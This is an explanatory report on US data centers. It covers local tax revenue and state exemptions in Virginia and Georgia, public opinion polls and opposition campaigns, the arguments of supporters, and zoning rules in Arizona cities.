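Loudoun County, Virginia, west of Washington, is at the heart of the world's largest data center market. It taxes land and buildings at $0.805 per $100 of assessed value and data center equipment at $4.15 per $100, according to Blue Ridge Leader, a local news outlet. Data centers supply 45 percent of local taxes in the fiscal 2027 budget and 69 percent of the growth in those taxes, according to *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a summary by the civic group Loudoun Coalition. One projection, reported by Royal Examiner, puts data centers' payments at $1.3 billion in 2027.

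Buddy Rizer runs Loudoun County's economic development office, which recruits the industry. In *Workloads Watts Where They Land*, Rizer (2025) estimated that data centers occupy less than 3 percent of the county's land and calculated that they pay $26 in tax for every $1 of services they use. The county cut its real estate tax rate from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in fiscal year 2012 to $0.805 in 2026. On a home worth $984,000, roughly the county average, the lower rate saves about $4,700 a year.

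That overstates what data centers save a homeowner, because rising home values alone would have let the county collect the same money at a lower rate. The average homeowner's real estate tax bill will still rise by about $141 in 2026, though the county is cutting its tax on vehicles to offset the increase.

Few counties can expect as much as Loudoun. Neighboring Prince William County collected $293.7 million from data centers in tax year 2024, 77 percent more than the year before, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). But *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission (JLARC), found that data centers provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five established markets. The share depends on how many data centers a place has and how it taxes them, and some localities have sharply cut their tax rates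 on computer equipment to attract the industry.

### What happens when the servers age

Data center equipment loses value quickly, so a county's tax revenue from it can fall even if no data center closes. If a county with Loudoun's tax rate values $1 billion of new servers at 50 percent of their cost in the first year and 10 percent in the fifth, the annual tax drops from $20.8 million to $4.2 million unless the operator buys new servers. Operators have typically replaced servers every three to five years, but Virginia officials report that more companies are now keeping equipment longer.

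Rizer told McClain, a Northern Virginia journalist, that data center growth in Loudoun was winding down and that the county was running out of room for very large campuses. Meanwhile, spending by county departments has grown by an average of 10 percent a year since fiscal year 2023. The new budget adds 234 staff positions, and salaries are hard to cut if revenue stalls.

The county has prepared for this better than most places could. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that the county held about $1.4 billion in reserves in 2025, more than five times as much as the city of Atlanta. Its supervisors created a fund in 2023 to absorb swings in data center taxes, and the proposed FY 2026 budget included another $47.7 million for it (Blue Ridge Leader, *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*). The county also uses some of the data center tax money to build roads and schools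 without borrowing, and this spending is easier to scale back than payroll. A small county with one data center has less protection, because one company's decision could remove much of its budget.

### Construction and permanent jobs

Building a data center takes many more people than running it. Company representatives told JLARC that a building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. A typical 250,000-square-foot data center then has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors.

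JLARC estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia, 59,000 from construction and 15,000 from operations. These figures include jobs at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. Construction jobs can last for years in Northern Virginia, where crews move from one project to the next, but may last only 18 months in a rural county with a single project.

Counts of the industry's own workers are much smaller. Operators that qualify for Virginia's sales tax exemption reported 9,395 jobs in fiscal year 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), but the state did not check the numbers. For Georgia, *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study for the state's auditors, estimated 1,873 permanent data center employees and 15,809 construction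 workers, who earned about $78,000 a year on average.

Virginia's tax exemption for data centers was worth $1.94 billion in 2025, or about $207,000 for each job the operators reported. Critics often cite figures like this, which show that the exemption is a very expensive way to create jobs. The cost per job is not enough to judge whether the exemption is worthwhile, because the main benefit of a data center is the tax it pays.

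### Exemptions, abatements and tax increment financing

About three dozen states offer some form of sales tax break for data centers, according to Bloomberg Government. A company with an exemption pays no sales tax on servers, and usually none on cooling equipment and generators. The exemption applies again each time the company replaces the equipment. The annual value of Virginia's exemption was $928 million in fiscal year 2023 and doubled over the next two years.

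States generally require a minimum investment and number of jobs in return for tax breaks. Georgia requires $250 million and 25 jobs in counties with more than 50,000 people. In counties with fewer than 30,000, it lowered the minimums in 2022 from $100 million and 20 jobs to $25 million and five jobs.

States have often adopted these breaks to compete with one another. In 2009, Apple was choosing between North Carolina and Virginia for a data center. North Carolina quickly passed a tax incentive worth an estimated $300 million over three decades and won the project. Virginia then created its own exemption to compete better for the next one.

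A local abatement reduces a project's property tax for a set number of years. Counties and development authorities negotiate each one separately, so two data centers in the same state can pay very different shares of the normal tax.

Tax increment financing leaves the tax in place but reserves the new revenue for costs tied to the project, such as roads and sewers. Suppose a farm pays $50,000 a year in tax and the data center that replaces it will pay $5 million. Local governments keep receiving $50,000 for their general budgets, and the other $4.95 million goes toward the project's costs. Once those costs are paid off, all the revenue goes to the general budgets. This can spare residents the cost of a new sewer line, but if the city borrows for the project and it then shrinks or stalls, the city may have to repay the debt from other money. Port Washington, Wisconsin, has held a referendum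 on such financing.

### One project worked through

Justice and Shepherd combined four metro Atlanta projects into one representative complex of three buildings. It is worth $2.28 billion, of which just over $1.8 billion is equipment. Georgia taxes 40 percent of a property's value, and the average local rate for these projects was 3.68 percent, so the annual tax before any abatement is:

$2.28 billion × 40% × 3.68% = $33.6 million

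Local governments waived an average of 17.3 percent of it. The table below also assumes that the complex has 50 permanent workers per building, uses $1 of services for every $26 it pays in taxes, as in Loudoun, and replaces its equipment every five years without paying the state's 4 percent sales tax.

| Each year | Total, $ million | Per permanent job |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax before abatement | 33.6 | $224,000 |
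| Abatement | −5.8 | −$39,000 |
| Local services | −1.1 | −$7,000 |
| **Left for local governments** | **26.7** | **$178,000** |
| State sales tax waived | −14.4 | −$96,000 |
| **State and local result** | **12.3** | **$82,000** |

The calculation leaves out income tax from workers and the local sales tax that the exemption also waives. It also values the equipment as if it were always new. If the servers are worth half their purchase price on average, local governments keep about $16 million instead of $26.7 million, and the combined state and local result is close to zero.

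The county benefits in either case, which helps explain why commissioners vote for projects. The state bears most of the cost of the subsidy and receives none of the property tax.

### How many data centers would have come anyway

The last line of the table is correct only as a record of money received and waived, and does not show what the subsidies achieved. If the complex would have gone to another state without them, the $14.4 million in sales tax was never available, and Georgia's governments are $26.7 million a year better off. If it would have come anyway, they have given up $20.2 million a year unnecessarily.

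Estimates of the share that would have come anyway differ enormously:

| Source | Share that would have come without the subsidy |
|---|---|
| Virginia Department of Taxation, 2026 | 10% |
| Georgia's first evaluation, 2022 | 10% |
| Justice and Shepherd, 2025 | 70% |
| Upjohn Institute, 2018, all industries | 75% to 98% |
| Good Jobs First, 2025 | 100%, by implication |

Both 10 percent figures come from a 2019 JLARC review of Virginia's exemption. Georgia's researchers borrowed that figure in 2022 because they had almost no data of their own. Three years later they had records of 34 data centers that used or had applied for the exemption, plus a national database of sites. They compared states over time, accounting for fixed differences between states and for changes in electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. They inferred data center employment from building size, so their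 estimate is far from exact, but it is better evidence than the borrowed figure.

The Upjohn Institute for Employment Research studied business incentives in general, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Data centers may respond more than most businesses to a sales tax exemption because they buy so much equipment. But Justice and Shepherd found that companies usually consider incentives last, after narrowing their list of sites by disaster risk, infrastructure and the cost of power.

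If there is a 30 percent chance that the subsidies determine where the representative complex is built, the expected loss is about $6 million a year. That chance would have to be at least 43 percent for the subsidies to break even, or more than 50 percent if the equipment loses value as described above.

Georgia's own evaluation shows a large loss for the state. Georgia gave up an estimated $474.2 million in fiscal year 2025 and gained $41.5 million in tax from the activity that the exemption attracted. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary of the study, calls this a 4 percent return, though the figures work out to about 9 cents on the dollar. The $474.2 million includes tax on data centers that would not have come without the exemption. Excluding them reduces the net cost to about $290 million. Offsetting that would take the local property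 tax from about 11 complexes like the one above, counting only those that would not have come without the exemption.

In January 2026, GPB (2026) reported that the auditors had cut their job figures by more than two-thirds without explaining the error. The new figures, 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 in operations, are exactly 30 percent of the old ones. The auditors had probably originally credited the exemption with every data center in the state, including the 70 percent that would have come without it.

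With that correction, the exemption supports about 10,100 jobs. Justice and Shepherd calculated that collecting the money and spending it on schools, health care and other services in Georgia would have supported about 10,400. The exemption produces more economic output ($1.33 billion, compared with $0.62 billion from the public spending), but most of its output comes from construction and would decline if building slowed.

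Virginia's official report reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that investments made in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 will bring in $5.3 billion in state and local tax over five years, compared with $3.2 billion in waived sales tax. The net gain for Virginia and its localities is $1.3 billion if only 10 percent of the investment would have come without the exemption.

With Georgia's 70 percent, the same calculation gives a loss of $3.9 billion instead of a gain. Virginia breaks even at about 25 percent. Georgia's estimate may not apply to Virginia, and a state that repealed its exemption while its neighbors kept theirs could lose more projects than the estimate suggests. But Northern Virginia also has fiber networks, skilled crews and nearby customers, so a figure as low as 10 percent is hard to believe.

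According to the report, localities are due to receive $3.6 billion of the new tax and the state only $1.7 billion, about half of what the exemption costs.

*Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), a report by the subsidy-tracking group Good Jobs First, found that at least 10 states were each losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to data center exemptions. A state that ended its exemption could recover no more than the tax it waives, since some companies would leave or never come.

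States have predicted the cost of data center tax breaks badly. Texas expected to waive about $130 million in 2025 and later raised the figure to more than $1 billion, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Georgia has raised its estimate for fiscal year 2026 to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed. That is four times what Justice and Shepherd projected for 2026, although the two figures may not cover the same taxes. Another 14 states do not disclose their losses, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

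### States that have cut their exemptions

In 2025, Florida limited its data center tax exemption to sites with at least 100 MW of computing equipment. This saves the state money on smaller sites but still subsidizes the largest ones, which use the most power and land. Minnesota repealed its sales tax exemption for the electricity that data centers use, and the AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Limit Corporate Tax Exemptions* recommends that other states do the same. In 2026, Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium on exemptions.

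In 2026, Virginia's Senate proposed repealing the state's exemption to recover $1.9 billion, and the dispute kept the legislature from adopting a budget in its regular session. Rizer argued that the industry had invested more than $200 billion in Virginia largely because of the exemption, and that the state should keep its word, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. JLARC had earlier offered the compromise of replacing the full exemption with a partial one after 2035, since most of the economic benefit comes during construction.

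Some tax experts reject the idea that these exemptions are subsidies. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that states are right to exempt business equipment, as they almost always do. A sales tax on servers would raise the price of the services they provide, which customers may already pay tax on. This argument is reasonable for equipment in general, but it is harder to apply to a rule like Florida's, which exempts a 100 MW data center but not a smaller competitor.

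### Home values

A data center can raise or lower nearby home prices. Noise, construction traffic and the view of a large windowless building make a house less attractive. But the same property can become more valuable if developers want the land and can buy it and get it rezoned. A report filed by the Town of Leesburg, in Loudoun County, listed 12 sales of data center sites in Northern Virginia in the second half of 2022, eight of them for more than $2 million an acre. A similar list from a year earlier had only one sale above that price.

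An owner inside a proposed site can therefore make a large profit, while a neighbor across the road makes none and has to live with the noise. Data centers can also raise home prices across a county by taking land that could have been used for housing, and by paying taxes that let the county lower its tax rates, which attracts buyers.

Loudoun's home prices have risen as the county has added data centers. In one annual assessment, single-family homes gained an average of 7.34 percent in developed areas and 5.85 percent in rural areas, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County*. The trade publication attributes the increase largely to a shortage of homes for sale.

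These figures rule out a collapse in the county's housing market, but they are weak evidence about the houses nearest a data center. To measure the effect on those houses, researchers would have to compare sales close to a site with sales of similar homes farther away, before and after the project was announced. They would also need to separate out houses that a developer might buy, because a few very high land prices could hide losses on nearby streets.

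### Community benefit agreements

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises something beyond its normal taxes, such as money for a park, training for local workers or a limit on noise. Unlike a countywide tax cut, it can direct some of the gains specifically to the people the project harms.

A neighborhood group can normally sue to enforce the agreement only if it is a party to the contract or has rights under it. Developers often sell or lease their sites, so the terms also have to bind later owners. The local government can enforce a promise that is a condition of the project's zoning or permit, though courts limit what a government may demand in exchange for an approval.

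Specific amounts, deadlines and money held as security also help. Georgia can require a data center seeking the sales tax exemption to post a bond of up to $20 million, which the data center forfeits if it does not make the required investment within seven years. A county could ask for a similar bond to back a developer's local promises.

It is hard to tell whether offers change votes. The revenue promised to Kingston before Bartow County approved the project was a forecast of taxes and fees rather than a separate benefit agreement, and the county may have approved the project without it. Douglas County's refusal shows that revenue does not always secure approval.

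Counties can also share the revenue without an agreement. Louisa County, in central Virginia, has used data center revenue to lower its personal property tax, according to Cville Right Now. Adams, a county official, would rather give homeowners rebates than cut the real estate tax rate, because the data centers would benefit from a lower rate too.

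## Who opposes data centers, who supports them, and why

Most Americans, including majorities of both parties' voters, oppose having an AI data center near their homes. Their reasons are mostly local, such as water, noise and the loss of land. Supporters tend to expect work or revenue from the projects, or think the country needs them to compete with China.

### What the polls found

UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65 percent of Americans oppose "the construction of an artificial intelligence data center in your local community," 11 percent support it, and 24 percent neither support nor oppose it. The University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 1,000 people and published the results on 14 September.

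*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a survey by the polling company Gallup, conducted from 2 to 18 March, that asked about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." It found 71 percent opposed, including 48 percent strongly opposed, and 27 percent in favor. The question had no neutral answer, which probably explains much of the gap in support between the two polls.

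Opposition to local data centers grew quickly during 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reported 49 percent opposed in a survey that ended in March and 61 percent in a survey of 1,320 adult citizens from 16 June to 19 July. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* reported 75 percent opposed in a mid-August poll of 2,045 registered voters for the research service Heatmap Pro. Only 4 percent strongly supported a local project, down from 13 percent a year earlier.

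Gallup and Annenberg differed by 22 points in March, so a change within one pollster's results is better evidence than a comparison between pollsters. Pew Research Center asked the same questions in January and again from 20 July to 9 August, when it surveyed 10,548 adults. The results appear in Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*:

| Share who call data centers mostly bad for | January | July–August | Change in points |
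|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | +15 |
| Energy costs at home | 38% | 50% | +12 |
| Neighbors' quality of life | 30% | 49% | +19 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | +9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | +9 |

Most people who hold these opinions do not live near a data center, according to Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026). CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that few people say they know a lot about the subject.

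### How the question changes the answer

Many people once accepted data centers as long as they were somewhere else. Voter support for building them across the United States fell from 65 percent in March 2025 to about 36 percent by April 2026, when 53 percent were opposed, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people, 57 percent opposed a data center in their own community, and 64 percent disagreed that building them rapidly was mainly a good thing. Dislike of nearby construction alone cannot explain opposition to building them nationwide.

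Polls that specify a distance do not always find more opposition. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a Politico/Public First poll in which 53 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33 percent of Donald Trump's opposed data centers within three miles of home. UMass, which asked about the vaguer "local community," found 81 and 52 percent opposed. Three miles is close to home, so the difference probably comes from the timing, the sample or the choice of answers.

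People object to data centers more than to most other large projects. In Gallup's March survey, 71 percent opposed a local data center, while 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. In a survey reported in Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026), data centers had the least support of ten kinds of development. Forty-nine percent of respondents would rather leave nearby land undeveloped, even if a data center were its only viable use.

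Opinions also depend on how much a project would add to residents' energy bills. In a poll reported in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*, support for a local data center fell by half if it would add $10 a month. At $25, 48 percent of the people who had been open to a project would oppose it. In the PJM region, capacity costs alone can already add about $11 a month.

Guarantees make data centers more acceptable. In a July survey of 3,424 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, most people in both parties said they would require data centers to pay for grid upgrades and use clean energy (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). About six in ten would also limit the number of new ones.

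In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, a political message that called for building data centers while protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their share had a net rating of +44, compared with +4 for a message about slowing or stopping construction. The second message also accused data centers of making "tech billionaires even richer," so the gap may partly reflect its tone. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for the advocacy group Climate Power, also finds voters more receptive to data centers that run on wind and solar power.

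Third Way's *What's in it for me?*, a study by a center-left think tank, finds that Americans would support data center construction if their communities gained substantially and did not bear the costs. But they do not trust technology companies or government to protect their interests. Developers may therefore win more support with enforceable contracts and published meter readings than with larger promises.

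### Party, region and income

Opposition is stronger among Democrats, but Republicans are opposed too. UMass found 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans against a local AI data center, with only 18 percent of Republicans in favor. Even among the strongest supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 42 percent were opposed and 25 percent were in favor.

The parties differ more in how strongly they oppose data centers. In March, Gallup found that 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans. Among women, 55 percent were strongly opposed, compared with 43 percent of men. Total opposition was higher in the Midwest (76 percent) and South (75 percent) than in the East (68 percent) and West (63 percent).

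Opposition did not differ meaningfully by income, race, education or whether people lived in a city. Gallup found no age gap either, but one may have opened since. In the summer, Annenberg found the most opposition among younger adults, and in the AP-NORC poll, 60 percent of people aged 18 to 29 were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 38 percent in 2025.

### What people say at public meetings

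More than 90 percent of the public comments in American Sentiment's database *America on Data Centers* opposed data centers. It covers 10,202 comments from 906 meetings of 417 local governments in 2026. Prophecy Gov, an AI startup in San Francisco, made the database, according to Tom's Hardware's *'America hates data centers,' new database reveals*.

The database classifies 9,232 comments as opposed, 718 as in favor and 252 as questions. It also labels the concerns in each comment, and most comments have several labels. The results page does not explain how the company assigned the labels or how often they are wrong, but it links each comment to the video, so anyone can check individual cases. The page calls the corruption accusations at these meetings "overwhelmingly false" without giving evidence.

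Speakers at public meetings are self-selected. They usually come because a project threatens something they value, and residents who mildly support it have little reason to attend. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* found that, of 1,000 people surveyed in May, 25.5 percent would consider speaking against a local proposal at a meeting, 8.9 percent would consider speaking for one, and 37.5 percent would take no action.

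By those answers, about 74 percent of the people willing to speak on either side are opponents. In the database, 93 percent of the comments that took a side were opposed. The difference seems to arise because opponents are more likely to follow through, or because meetings about the least popular projects attract the most speakers. In the UMass poll, 86 percent of respondents who weren't neutral were opposed. Meetings exaggerate the opposition, but most people who take a side are opposed.

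Of the comments that took a side, 92.4 percent were opposed in counties that voted Democratic and 93.1 percent in counties that voted Republican. Nobody spoke in favor at 73 percent of the meetings. At the rest, opponents outnumbered supporters by about six to one.

Companies have begun to use similar data. *Tech firms monitor city council meetings to track data center sentiment* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the startup Hamlet collects recordings of council meetings and tags comments as friendly or hostile to a potential project. A developer could use this information to address complaints early, or to find towns where few people complain.

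### How much each motive weighs

Pollsters get a different ranking of reasons when they let people answer in their own words than when they offer a list. UMass used AI to sort the written answers. Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in a separate web survey in April.

| Reason | UMass Poll | Gallup, opponents | American Sentiment, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and resources | 28% | 50% resource use, 16% pollution | 36% water use |
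| Land use and quality of life | 15% | about 20% | 34% |
| Bills and other costs | 10% | about 20% | – |
| Lack of transparency | – | – | 33% |
| AI or its industry | 13% | most of the remainder | 21% mention AI |

The categories do not match exactly, but environmental and other local concerns come well ahead of AI in all three. Electricity bills rank surprisingly low, though far more people cite them when a pollster names them. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, which Fortune reported, 67 percent pointed to rising energy bills as a reason for opposition, and about half were concerned about the local environment.

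Concern about electricity bills may be common but decide few people's opinions of data centers. In Gallup's survey, people who worried about the environment were 26 points more likely to oppose a local data center than those who did not. For worries about the cost and supply of energy, the gap was only 8 points. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) similarly reports that, in a Harvard survey, the expected effect on community life mattered more than the effect on power prices.

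Concern about farmland and landscape is greatest in rural areas, where developers plan most new sites. Rural speakers mentioned the loss of farmland or wildlife in 29 percent of comments, compared with 20 percent in cities and suburbs. Speakers mentioned community character in 20.8 percent of comments in heavily Republican counties and 6.2 percent in heavily Democratic ones, where they more often mentioned climate change.

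Distrust of large companies is part of most of the other complaints. Someone raised it at 70 percent of the meetings in the database, and 59 percent of voters in the Milltown survey objected that companies would keep most of the gains from AI. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) quotes Nancy Antunes, a retired Democrat in Massachusetts, as saying that decisions "are being made for the company, not for the community." Speakers named Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft about four times as often as OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which suggests that many see the dispute over data centers as one with big technology companies in general.

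Objection to AI itself is harder to measure. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, the statistician Nate Silver (2026) argues that much of the public's uncertainty about AI has turned into anxiety about data centers. Opponents in New England told Bishop (2026), in *Behind the data center backlash, anxiety about AI*, that they do not trust the AI industry. Echelon Insights' *What do voters actually think about data centers?* offers some indirect support. Voters overwhelmingly welcomed a hypothetical car factory, steel factory or Amazon distribution center in their community, but not a data center. Factories also use water and make noise, so water use and noise alone cannot explain the difference. Jobs might explain it, since a factory has many more permanent ones than a data center.

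Two findings suggest that AI is not the main cause of opposition. In Annenberg's polling, local opposition rose 12 points while views on AI regulation stayed the same. Change Research found national support of 37 percent among voters given a description of data centers that didn't mention AI, and 35 percent among those given one that did. The second finding is weak evidence because by April many voters probably thought of AI even when it wasn't mentioned.

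Public comments may also understate concern about AI as a motive. A council deciding a rezoning can act on traffic or noise but has little power over AI's effect on employment, so a speaker who fears for their job has good reason to talk about water instead. If UMass's figures are shares of all respondents, as their total of 66 percent suggests, AI or its industry was the main reason for about a fifth of opponents. That category combines fears about jobs, safety and surveillance with distrust of the companies, so it doesn't show which matters most.

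### How opposition groups form and work

An opposition group usually begins when one neighbor sees a sign or notice and tells others online. Project Sail's opponents, for example, organized through a Facebook group. An online group is free, reaches people who never read legal notices, and lets members divide up the reading of an application several hundred pages long.

Opponents next file requests under state open-records laws, which let anyone ask for officials' emails and other documents. Such requests produced the Hermantown emails and the Fayette County water letter. A single discovery like these can change a campaign by shifting the argument from forecasts to whether officials told the truth.

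The group then tries to bring a large crowd to the hearing. A crowd shows elected officials how many voters care, though it cannot change the legal test for a rezoning. Members often divide up the subjects beforehand so that they don't spend their few minutes of speaking time repeating each other. Petitions are the easiest step, and 40.1 percent of people in the Verasight survey would consider signing one. Fewer would consider contacting an official (27.9 percent) or attending a protest (20.4 percent).

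If the vote goes against them, opponents may sue. In Georgia they have 30 days to file, so they need a lawyer and money almost at once, and the groups that can sue are often those that formed well before the vote. A lawsuit can also delay a project, as the one in Statesboro did.

Local groups learn from one another and from national organizations, some of which supply guides or lawyers. A new group, for example, can ask the developer the same questions another town asked.

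These campaigns often bring together people who disagree about almost everything else. *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) describes the issue as cutting across parties and creating unexpected alliances. A conservative farmer who wants to protect farmland and a climate activist can both ask a council to reject a data center, but they may find it harder to agree on conditions for approving one. About eight in ten Democrats support requiring data centers to use clean energy, compared with only 56 percent of Republicans, and a large solar farm built to meet that requirement could take up the land the farmer hoped to save.

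A few opponents have resorted to threats. On 18 August, days after the 5–2 vote in Marietta, the city said it was monitoring "threatening comments directed toward City leadership" on social media, WSB-TV reported. Most opponents sign petitions and speak at meetings, so such posts are not representative of the movement. They can still discourage residents from serving on a council, and they make it easier for officials to dismiss other critics.

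### Do outsiders or foreign money drive the movement?

Some defenders of the industry say outside activists or foreign money are behind the opposition. Opponents do get outside help from national organizations such as the NAACP and Earthjustice, and protests in 42 states on one day required coordination.

But outsiders cannot account for most of the opposition. Surveys by many organizations have found majorities against local data centers, and activists cannot raise those numbers by sending more people to a meeting, because pollsters choose their own respondents. At the meetings, two-thirds of the comments came from speakers who described themselves as residents, and 97 percent of those who took a side were opposed. Some may not have been residents, but sending thousands of impostors to speak before 417 governments would take an enormous operation.

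Polls and comments cannot show who pays for an organization's staff or lawyers. Proving that foreign money drives the movement would require tracing grants to particular campaigns and showing that those campaigns would have been much weaker without them. Evidence that one national group had a foreign donor would not be enough, because many local groups formed before any national group got involved.

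### The case for building

Union workers are the only group in American Sentiment's data that mostly supports data centers. Of 183 comments from people who said they were union workers, 79 percent were in favor, and these made up about a fifth of all supportive comments. On 15 September, about a hundred tradesmen rallied for a multibillion-dollar project in Westfield, Massachusetts, outnumbering the dozen or so opponents (Paleologopoulos, 2026, *As Westfield data center permit vote looms*).

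Their argument is strong because the work is certain if construction goes ahead, and electricians and pipefitters can move on to the next project when it ends. Eriech Tapia, a Virginia Republican, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that the growth in temporary construction workers is "vitally important to the U.S. economy." Jobs are also the reason supporters give most often. In Gallup's survey, 55 percent of supporters mentioned jobs and 13 percent mentioned tax revenue.

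Landowners who want to sell argue that rejecting a project makes one family give up a large profit so that others can keep a view they do not own. Neighbors reply that noise can make their own property less pleasant to live in. In the database, 97 percent of the comments from self-described property owners were opposed, presumably because a project has many more neighbors than sellers.

Local officials who support data centers say the revenue could pay for services residents already want, such as better roads in Douglas County. If officials reject a project, they still have to find money for those services, usually from the same residents who opposed the project at the hearing.

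The industry says much of the opposition rests on poor information. Levi, of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Pluribus News (*Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*) that companies needed to better inform the public about their responsible water use and "our commitment to paying for the energy we use." Many new sites do use far less water than people fear. But more information may not win people over. In a January Pew Research Center survey, 67 percent of those who had heard a lot about data centers called them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little. People who already dislike data centers may follow the news more closely, so this does not prove that learning about them causes opposition.

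Other supporters in the UMass poll said the United States needs more data centers to stay ahead of China economically. Trump has made a similar economic argument about local communities, writing on his social network that those that block data centers are choosing poverty over a great deal of money, TechRadar reported. In a survey by the Rainey Center, a policy organization, 66 percent of voters said it was extremely or very important not to store Americans' data in China or other adversary countries. But when asked to weigh building in the United States against local concerns about electricity and water, more sided with the local concerns, by a growing margin.

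The broadest argument for building data centers is that people benefit from AI. Silver, for example, has spent about 700 hours since March working on sports and political models with AI coding assistants. But a user gets the same help from a data center 500 miles away, so this argument establishes that the country needs data centers but not that any particular town should accept one. Supporters can answer that if every town refuses for this reason, nobody gets the benefits. That is a good reason to share the gains with towns that accept data centers, and the answer is more persuasive to residents who believe they will receive a share.

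## Zoning rules and moratoriums that cities adopt

Scottsdale, Arizona, has begun to write rules for data centers before any developer applies. Acting early helps because a project that is far enough along can usually finish under the old rules. But in Arizona a landowner can demand compensation for a new rule even if nobody has proposed a data center.

### The Scottsdale decision

Scottsdale's code does not define data centers or set rules for them. *Data Center Handout* (2026), a comparison of municipal rules, lists Scottsdale, Glendale and Peoria among the cities that have no separate data center ordinance and generally rely on their ordinary industrial and commercial standards.

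City of Scottsdale's *July 1, 2026 Regular Meeting and Work Study Session Closed Caption Transcript* (2026) records Mayor Lisa Borowsky asking for two items on a later agenda, an ordinance for large water users and zoning requirements for data centers, especially on noise and water. She wanted the zoning rules "on the books as soon as possible" so that the city would not be writing them while an application was pending. Councilwoman Solange Whitehead seconded both motions, and nobody commented on the data center motion before the vote.

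Borowsky suggested that the water ordinance cover anyone who uses at least 250,000 gallons a year. Two or three households use that much, so she probably meant 250,000 gallons a day. Recalling the city attorney's advice, she also said the city would have risked a lawsuit if it had required Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, to bring its own water. A general ordinance would probably be easier to defend than a demand on one company.

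By September, someone from Baker Development had approached Whitehead at an event about possibly building a data center in Scottsdale, according to *Developer May Be Eyeing Data Center in Scottsdale* (Graber, 2026). Whitehead said she ended the conversation before they got to details. Nobody had filed an application.

In November, the Scottsdale council directed the city attorney to explore regulations. Whitehead cited concerns about noise, water use and energy demand. Councilman Adam Kwasman said data centers were "not an issue in Scottsdale" and called the discussion "grandstanding," but he supported the motion. Borowsky wanted the attorney to look at safeguards that other communities use. The council has not set a date to discuss restrictions, Focal News reported.

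Kwasman has a point about the largest projects, since city staff say Scottsdale lacks the sites for them. Smaller ones are more plausible. Marietta, Georgia, approved a data center that needs only about 11 acres. Malcolm Sebal, a resident, worried that a data center might replace an elementary school near his home that is due to close. Rules written only for hyperscale data centers would not address his concern.

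### The tools, from mildest to strongest

The mildest change is to define data centers in the zoning code. A code lists the uses allowed in each district, and if data centers are not listed, staff have to decide which listed use they most resemble. The City of Phoenix explained in 2025 that data centers had historically been similar in size and scope to offices or telecommunication facilities. If staff still treated them that way, a very large data center might qualify for by-right approval. The City of Mesa's *Ordinance No. 5957* defines data centers and adds them to the city's land-use tables, so staff no longer have to choose the closest listed use.

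A size threshold determines which buildings face stricter rules. Tucson's draft set it at 50,000 square feet. St. Cloud, Minnesota, has drafted a rule that would cover sites with at least 2,000 servers in buildings larger than 10,000 square feet, or any site that uses at least 50 MW. Floor area is easy to check on a drawing, but megawatts are a better guide to a site's heat and electricity use, because chips are getting denser and a modest building can draw a lot of power. Either kind of rule has to cover later expansions, or a developer can start just below the threshold and expand past it later.

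Setbacks keep data centers a minimum distance from homes. St. Cloud's draft requires a quarter of a mile, and Tucson's rules require half a mile. Tucson residents told the council that half a mile was too little to protect them from noise and heat, according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council approves regulations on large scale data centers* (2026).

Long setbacks also rule out a lot of land. A half-mile circle around one house covers about 500 acres, and a quarter-mile circle about 125. In a built-up city, the circles overlap until little industrial land is left, so a setback can amount to a ban. A council can check for this by mapping the setback before it votes.

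Cities can require studies that predict a data center's noise or water use, and they can limit how the site operates after it opens. The City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026) describes both, along with requirements for proof of adequate water and power, environmental reviews and disclosure of the site's energy mix. Residents objected that the proposed rules lacked penalties for developers who break them. Phoenix's draft called for a noise study only within 300 feet of a residential district, a short distance given how far a low hum can travel.

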